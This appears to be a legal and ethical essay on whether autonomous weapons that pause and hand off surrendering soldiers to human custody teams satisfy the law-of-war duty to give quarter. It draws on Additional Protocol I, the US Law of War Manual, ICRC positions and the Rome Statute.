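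In Mosul in 2017, Islamic State fighters feigned surrender to carry out a mass suicide attack on Iraqi forces. The Iraqis told them to come forward in small groups, and they refused. Such a demand limits how many people one bomber can kill, and the refusal was a warning that the surrender might be false.

Sri Lanka's civil war shows what such suspicion can lead to. In 2001 the head of the army said that the Tamil Tigers, the rebel force, often hid suicide bombers among people who were surrendering, and that few of his soldiers would risk taking prisoners. They shot Tigers on sight instead. He had an obvious interest in blaming the enemy for the shortage of prisoners, so his account is weak evidence of how often the Tigers used the trick. But it is a believable description of how an army excuses killing people who surrender. The killings are also close to the outcome that Sparrow fears, though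 they did not involve autonomous weapons.

A handoff gives the team time to study the weapon's video before setting out, which the Marines in Iraq did not have. But it also gives an ambusher time to prepare, and he knows that soldiers will come to the place where he raised his hands. He could mine the path or give the position to his own artillery.

The best safeguard is probably to make the person leave his original position. The force picks a meeting point a few hundred metres away and out of sight of that position, and the weapon guides him there. It watches him throughout the walk and checks whether anyone follows. If several people are surrendering, they come one at a time, as the three men in the DevDroid video did. A ground robot can go up to each of them before any soldier does, so that if one is wearing a bomb, it destroys the robot instead of killing a soldier.

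A meeting point doesn't help someone too badly wounded to move, and it can put someone who is able to walk there in more danger. As the survival calculation showed, walking in the open may be more dangerous than waiting in a dugout. In that case, the force reduces the risk to its own soldiers by increasing the risk to the person surrendering.

### What a captor may demand

The law allows captors to pass some of the risk to the person surrendering. During the 1982 Falklands War, a British lieutenant and two soldiers walked forward at Goose Green to accept what they took to be a surrender under a white flag, and enemy fire killed all three. One group of Argentines may have been giving up while another, unaware of the flag, was still fighting. Buchan cites the head of the British Army's legal services during that war, who advised that troops still under fire could stay in their positions and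 require the people surrendering to come to them.

Anyone who refused such an order could lose his protection, because surrender includes a continuing duty to obey the captor. Buchan finds that states interpret this duty broadly and treat a refusal to kneel, lie down or keep still as a hostile act. But he thinks the demands must be reasonable, and that captors can't order people into danger and then attack them for refusing. Likewise, the British advice didn't apply if coming forward would put the prisoners at risk from crossfire.

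In a battle full of drones and scattered mines, almost any order to cross open ground puts a person in danger. The force can still invite him to follow a drone, and many people will accept, but it can't treat him as a fighter just because he stays in his trench. The weapon's software should therefore never count failure to follow as a hostile act, particularly when he may not have heard or understood the instruction.

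The same caution applies to radio calls. According to Buchan, the official commentary on the Protocol lists trying to communicate with one's own side as an example of a hostile act. Someone speaking into a radio might be directing artillery or begging his comrades not to shoot him. Camera footage can't show which, so the weapon should order him to put the radio down, and should alert a human, before it does anything else.

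Soldiers can also respond to resistance in ways that a machine can't. In another test question from Jasutis and colleagues, an unarmed man struggles as soldiers try to tie his hands. They may use whatever force is reasonable and necessary to restrain him, but they may not attack him. Four soldiers can hold him down, but a drone carrying only an explosive charge would have to leave him alone.

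## Whether the handoff satisfies the duty to give quarter

A weapon that leaves a surrendering person alone may already have met its legal duty. It is harder to tell whether the force behind it has met its own. The case that the handoff satisfies the duty to give quarter has four premises:

1. A clear surrender ends the enemy's right to attack the person surrendering.
2. A pause respects that protection if it binds all of the attacker's weapons.
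3. Quarter does not require immediate custody.
4. Using a weapon with no custody team nearby is not itself a denial of quarter.

If all four hold, the force gives quarter to everyone whose surrender its weapons detect, though not to the people they miss.

### Surrender when nobody can accept it

The United States attaches a condition to the first premise. Under section 5.9.3.3 of the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, a surrender protects someone only if the other side can feasibly accept it. Jasutis and colleagues explain that taking custody has to be practical and safe. The 2023 edition, which is the third update since 2015 according to the department's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, keeps this condition. The main change, according to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), was a presumption that people and objects are protected unless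 the available information indicates that they are military targets. This presumption gives little protection to a known enemy soldier whose surrender is the only thing in doubt.

Two examples show what the condition is for. In the first, the crew of an anti-aircraft gun fire at one aircraft and raise their hands seconds before another attacks. The attacking aircraft can't land to accept their surrender. In the second, a soldier in an infantry assault drops his rifle fifty metres from the enemy trench while his comrades keep charging. He can't reasonably expect the defenders to take him prisoner while they are fighting off everyone else.

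Rule 104 of the Oslo Manual, a restatement of the law by a group of experts, similarly allows that a surrender by ground troops to an aircraft may be invalid if nobody can take them into custody. Some of the experts thought custody had no bearing on whether a surrender was genuine, while others thought nobody could surrender to an aircraft that had no way of capturing them. A middle group wanted to decide case by case, depending, for instance, on how close the attacker's own troops were.

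Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte, in Articles of War, defend the case-by-case approach, which they call predominant. They think it protects soldiers who can realistically be captured, while letting commanders limit the risk to their own troops and guard against abuse. The American lawyer in the 2007 Apache case took the strict view, which they note the scholar Adam Roberts criticised as "dogmatic".

Jasutis and colleagues reject the feasibility condition altogether, because Article 41 doesn't mention it. They also object to the American manual's word "offer", because it suggests that the enemy is free to refuse a surrender.

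They have the stronger textual argument. The two examples don't need a feasibility condition anyway, since Article 41 applies only to people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as out of the fight. A pilot who arrives seconds after the gun crew raise their hands may have had no chance to notice. The lone soldier in the middle of an assault may not have made his intention clear to anyone. The condition makes a difference only when the attacker sees a clear surrender, has time to stop and has nobody to send, which is the situation the handoff is designed for.

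Article 41 already addresses the best argument for the feasibility condition, which is that a soldier whom nobody can collect may be fighting again by evening. That argument has some force because Buchan traces the rule on surrender partly to the lack of any military need to attack people who have left the fight. But Article 41 withdraws protection from anyone who commits a hostile act or tries to escape. It also requires a force to release prisoners it can't evacuate, and it would be strange if the force could lawfully have shot them for that reason a minute before they came into its power. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, so this argument from its text applies less directly to US forces, although the customary rule has no feasibility condition either.

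Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte stress that the American manual also bars a force from refusing a surrender because it would be "militarily inconvenient or impractical to guard or care for detainees". This rule is in tension with a condition that custody be practical, but the two are consistent if the condition applies to the moment of capture and the rule to the work that follows. A commander could then refuse to stop an assault halfway through, but he couldn't refuse prisoners on the grounds that they would tie up his guards.

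Unlike troops fighting off an assault, a weapon hovering over a man with raised hands can usually stop at almost no risk to its own side. The question should also be whether the force as a whole can take custody, since nobody expects a drone to do so. On that reading, the handoff makes surrender easier to accept even under the American rule, because the force learns where to send people.

The feasibility condition creates a bad incentive. If a surrender counts only when someone can collect the person, an army that trains no custody teams keeps a wider right to attack than one that trains them. The manual's limit should prevent this, but a lawyer could argue that a team 200 kilometres away is more than an inconvenience.

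### What the pause has to bind

Article 41 applies to each attack separately, so a pause by one drone satisfies it only for that drone. A second drone from the same army could still select the surrendering man and kill him.

Whether the army has then broken the law depends on what it should have recognised. Buchan proposes a three-part test for surrender. The person must do something that clearly shows he has stopped fighting, it must be reasonable in the circumstances to expect the enemy to notice, and he must submit unconditionally to the enemy's authority. The second part is hard to apply when a weapon has detected the surrender but nobody in the army knows about it. The detection should count even before an officer has read about it, because the army built the sensor and could otherwise too easily excuse itself by arguing that nobody on its side knew.

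Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions, supports the same conclusion. It requires a force to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target has special protection. The pause suspends the attack by one weapon. To stop attacks by other weapons, the force has to pass on the information by whatever means it reasonably can, such as the no-fire area and the direct "hold fire" message.

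The second premise does not require the whole force to stop firing nearby. The law forbids the force to aim at the man who has surrendered, but his comrades in the next trench remain lawful targets. If fragments from a shell aimed at them kill him, the force has not made him the object of an attack. Buchan treats such a death as lawful if the harm was not excessive compared with the military advantage, as do Jasutis and colleagues. The treaty rule they rely on mentions only harm to civilians, so whether it applies to a surrendered soldier is less settled than they suggest. A no-fire area that stops all fire near him therefore probably goes further than the law requires, and a commander can shrink it without necessarily breaking the law.

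### Quarter before custody

For medieval knights, sparing an enemy was closely linked to capturing him, because a captive knight was worth a ransom. The modern rules protect a person who has surrendered whether or not anyone takes him into custody.

The New Zealand manual that Jasutis and colleagues cite supports delaying custody, since it lets a force make surrendering soldiers wait for a lull or for more troops. The manual is better read as delaying only custody, so that the soldiers are protected from attack while they wait. Article 41 protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and the ICRC likewise treats surrender as a unilateral act. If a surrender had no effect until the other side accepted it, the force could keep shooting until the lull came, and a handoff would protect nobody until the custody team arrived. The force can therefore tell a soldier to stay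 in his trench until dark, but it can't attack him in the meantime for being there.

The third premise therefore holds, but the New Zealand rule only partly supports it. The rule assumes that the enemy's soldiers are nearby and will eventually come. A lull may last an hour and reinforcements may take an afternoon, but the rule doesn't help an army that has no plan to send anyone.

Coleman, the military ethicist who thinks surrender requires a unit able to take control, would reject this premise. If nobody can surrender to a machine, the machine doesn't need to recognise surrender. But Sparrow believes the ban on denying quarter would prohibit an army from sending such machines out to hunt people for long periods, because no one could surrender to them.

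### Sending the weapon where no custody team can go

The fourth premise is the weakest. Its strength depends largely on how long the weapon operates without a human looking at its targets, and Sparrow distinguishes two kinds of case.

In the short-flight case, which he calls a "tight leash", the weapon travels very fast or only a short distance, and it chooses among a few targets that the person launching it can already see. That person can check that none of them is surrendering, and there is little time for anything to change before impact. The weapon's inability to recognise surrender therefore matters much less.

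In the long-loiter, or "long leash", case, the weapon may search for a long time and attack targets that nobody had singled out at launch. Sparrow's example is an uncrewed submarine ordered to attack all military shipping in a wide area. The person who launches it has little idea which ships will have surrendered by the time it finds them.

Sparrow also points out that if launching such a weapon counts as attacking everything it might strike, the risk of attacking someone who has surrendered grows with the number of possible targets. Suppose each enemy soldier has a 1% chance of having surrendered by the time the weapon reaches him. The chance that at least one has surrendered is about 5% with five soldiers in the target area and about 87% with 200.

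The risk also grows with time, though Sparrow expects it to grow less than proportionally, because captors will eventually take away the people who have surrendered. That assumption fails where no custody team can go, because they stay on the battlefield and weapons continue to encounter them.

Suppose an autonomous weapon examines each waiting person once an hour, and each time there is a 2% chance that it fails to recognise the surrender and attacks. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack on a given person after n hours is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

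| Time until custody | Chance of at least one mistaken attack |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2% |
| 6 hours | 11% |
| 24 hours | 38% |
| 3 days | 77% |

The 2% figure is invented, and a working no-fire area would greatly reduce how often a weapon had to judge the same person again. Still, the table shows why judging the weapon separately from the custody plan is misleading. Software that seems very reliable in a single encounter can kill someone it has to judge repeatedly throughout the day.

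For Sparrow, whether sending the weapon out anyway is a denial of quarter depends on what the rule requires. It may only forbid a force from deliberately denying people the chance to surrender, or it may also require the force to safeguard that chance.

Ordinary practice supports the narrow reading. Armies fire artillery and drop bombs without first giving anyone a chance to surrender, and Sparrow reports Coleman's observation that soldiers typically have no duty to offer one. A commander who wishes his weapon were better at recognising surrender doesn't intend that there be no survivors.

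But Article 40 also covers how a force fights, regardless of what its commander intends. The ICRC cites the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu, who argues that using autonomous weapons without the ability to identify and spare people who have surrendered would violate the rule.

A position between the two seems most reasonable. An army doesn't have to create an opportunity to surrender before every attack, but it can't adopt a method it knows will remove almost every opportunity. A weapon that reliably stops for raised hands meets this standard even with no custody team near, because the people it detects survive. The standard gets harder to meet as the area, the flight time and the number of weapons grow. An army that switched off the pause because it had nobody to send to take custody would not meet it.

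Autonomous weapons can be compared to mines, which also strike long after anyone has looked at the target. Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that anti-tank mines are lawful even though they can't recognise surrender. Critics cite the ban on anti-personnel mines and a 1907 treaty that prohibits drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour. Sparrow doubts that the comparison settles the matter. He says he is "conflicted" because he can imagine accepting a low enough risk, but still feels it would be wrong to launch a weapon that might strike months later even if its target had surrendered.

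The 1907 rule supports giving each weapon time-limited permission to attack. John Canning, an early American writer on armed robots, proposed another limit, which is to program them to attack only forces that are firing. Such a weapon would be unlikely to strike a man with his hands up. Sparrow objects that enemy soldiers would stop shooting whenever it came near, so it could not attack troops who were moving or waiting in position. An army would lose a good deal by accepting this limit, but the limit would make the fourth premise much easier to defend where nobody can collect prisoners for a day or more.

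### The ICRC's proposed ban and the replies

The ICRC would go further than any of these limits. It wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. A weapon with a handoff would fall under the ban because it still attacks people without human approval whenever it detects no surrender.

The ICRC treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that began when a human activated the weapon. The commander must therefore judge in advance whether every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes, including surrender and injury. The ICRC thinks this is sometimes manageable when the target is a radar or a warship, because what makes such an object a target rarely changes. When the targets are people, the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat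 situations" without a significant risk of violations.

The ICRC also argues from the history of weapons treaties that the most successful bans are those that states agreed before armies used the weapon, as with blinding lasers. It acknowledges that states sometimes ban weapons that the general rules of war would not forbid in every use. The ICRC is therefore calling for new law, and its proposal does not by itself make it illegal for an army to use the weapons it wants banned.

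In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller argue that many people who call for a ban underestimate what machines may become able to do and overestimate human soldiers, who make decisions under fear, fatigue and bias. The roboticist Ronald Arkin likewise defends the lowest of Sparrow's three standards, under which machines need only match real soldiers.

Frightened soldiers do shoot people who are giving up, and a drone has no life to lose by waiting a few seconds. This is a serious objection to comparing machines with a perfect soldier. If autonomous weapons killed fewer surrendering people than soldiers did in the same conditions, a ban on the weapons would be hard to justify as protection for people who surrender.

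But this reply doesn't fully answer the ICRC's objection, which also concerns whether a human can judge an attack on a person nobody has yet identified. A lower average error rate doesn't supply that judgment. Errors may also be shared across machines. If one soldier misses a gesture, the man beside him may understand it, but a thousand copies of the same software may all miss it. The comparison also has to include what happens after a surrender. A squad that accepts one can usually take the prisoner away, whereas a machine may leave him where another machine will find him.

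The handoff weakens the ICRC's case somewhat, because humans get time to decide what to do once the weapon detects a possible surrender. But they don't review its other strikes beforehand, including those on people whose surrender it missed. If states adopted the ban, a handoff would still be useful for the anti-vehicle weapons that the ICRC would permit. A tank crew that turns its gun away and climbs out gives a machine a much clearer signal than a wounded man's gesture, and someone would still need to take the crew into custody.

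### Intent and the war crimes in the Rome Statute

An army can break the rules on quarter without anyone in it committing a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires proof of a person's state of mind as well as of what happened.

The International Criminal Court can prosecute both killing or wounding a fighter who has surrendered and declaring that no quarter will be given. The court's Elements of Crimes set out what prosecutors must prove. The first crime requires that the accused was aware of the facts that put the victim out of the fight. For the second, prosecutors must show that the accused declared or ordered that there should be no survivors, did so to threaten the enemy or to fight on that basis, and had effective command or control over the forces receiving the declaration or order.

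Article 30 of the Statute sets the general standard of intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted that phrase as requiring virtual certainty, so a commander who merely takes a bad risk does not meet the standard.

This makes many deaths caused by autonomous weapons hard to prosecute as either crime. When a weapon misses a man's signal of surrender and kills him, usually no human knew he existed. The commander knew only that mistakes were possible. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if test results or earlier incidents had shown the commander that the weapon was practically certain to kill surrendering people on a particular mission. Even then, his lawyers could argue that he was not aware of any actual surrender, and it is uncertain whether such general knowledge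 would be enough.

The second crime is also hard to apply to machines. A commander who tells his troops to leave nobody alive has clearly given the order. But if he activates weapons whose software ignores surrender, the only "forces" receiving his instructions may be machines. A court might look at his orders to the human crews who program and launch the weapons. An instruction to disable surrender detection so that nobody survives would be strong evidence.

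Once an officer has opened an alert showing a man with his hands up, he can hardly claim he didn't know about the surrender. This should make officers more careful, but it also gives a cynical army a reason not to build alerts at all. The answer is to hold the state responsible whether or not anyone can be convicted. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations, even without proof that a particular officer intended the death.

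### Four cases

Suppose first that a custody team is 20 minutes away. The weapon pauses, headquarters confirms the alert and sets up a no-fire area, and the team sets out. The force complies under every main view of feasibility, since it can take custody and is doing so. The officer couldn't lawfully cancel the no-fire area and order an attack because guarding the man would take soldiers he wanted elsewhere, but he could delay the team if the route came under fire. If the man died from his own side's artillery during those 20 minutes, the force would not have denied him quarter.

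If no team can arrive within a day, the answer depends on the dispute over feasibility. Under the text of Article 41, the force still can't attack him. Under the strictest view of surrender to aircraft, he may never have surrendered. Under the case-by-case view the point is arguable, but a force that can safely hold its fire and offer him a route to its lines has a weak claim that accepting his surrender is impossible, and it should offer the route or let him go.

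The day's delay is a more serious problem for the commander who planned the mission. One unexpected surrender far from any troops doesn't show that he was fighting on the basis that there would be no survivors. The case against him is much stronger if he sends hundreds of long-loiter weapons to the same place every week, knows that people surrender there and makes no provision for them. It is stronger still if his records show that the weapons often attack people who surrendered hours earlier.

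In the third case, the weapon detects the surrender but has lost its link to headquarters. It must still hold its fire, because the man's protection doesn't depend on whether headquarters knows about him. If it leaves without hurting him, it has spared his life, even though the handoff failed. But the rest of the force is still a danger to him. An army that expected jamming and gave its weapons no way to warn nearby forces would struggle to argue that it had taken every reasonable precaution.

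In the last case, a second weapon kills the man while the first is holding its fire. If the second weapon was already on a short flight when he raised his hands and nobody could recall it, his death resembles Sparrow's torpedo example and is probably a tragedy but not a violation. If it had been searching the area for hours with an outdated map, the army has a much weaker defence, because it chose to let the weapon keep attacking people without current information even though another of its machines had already detected the surrender.

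Even then, it is possible that nobody committed a war crime, because the alert may not have reached anyone. If an officer had read the alert, seen the man's raised hands in the video and still allowed the second weapon to strike him, the record of the alert would be evidence that the officer knew the man was surrendering.
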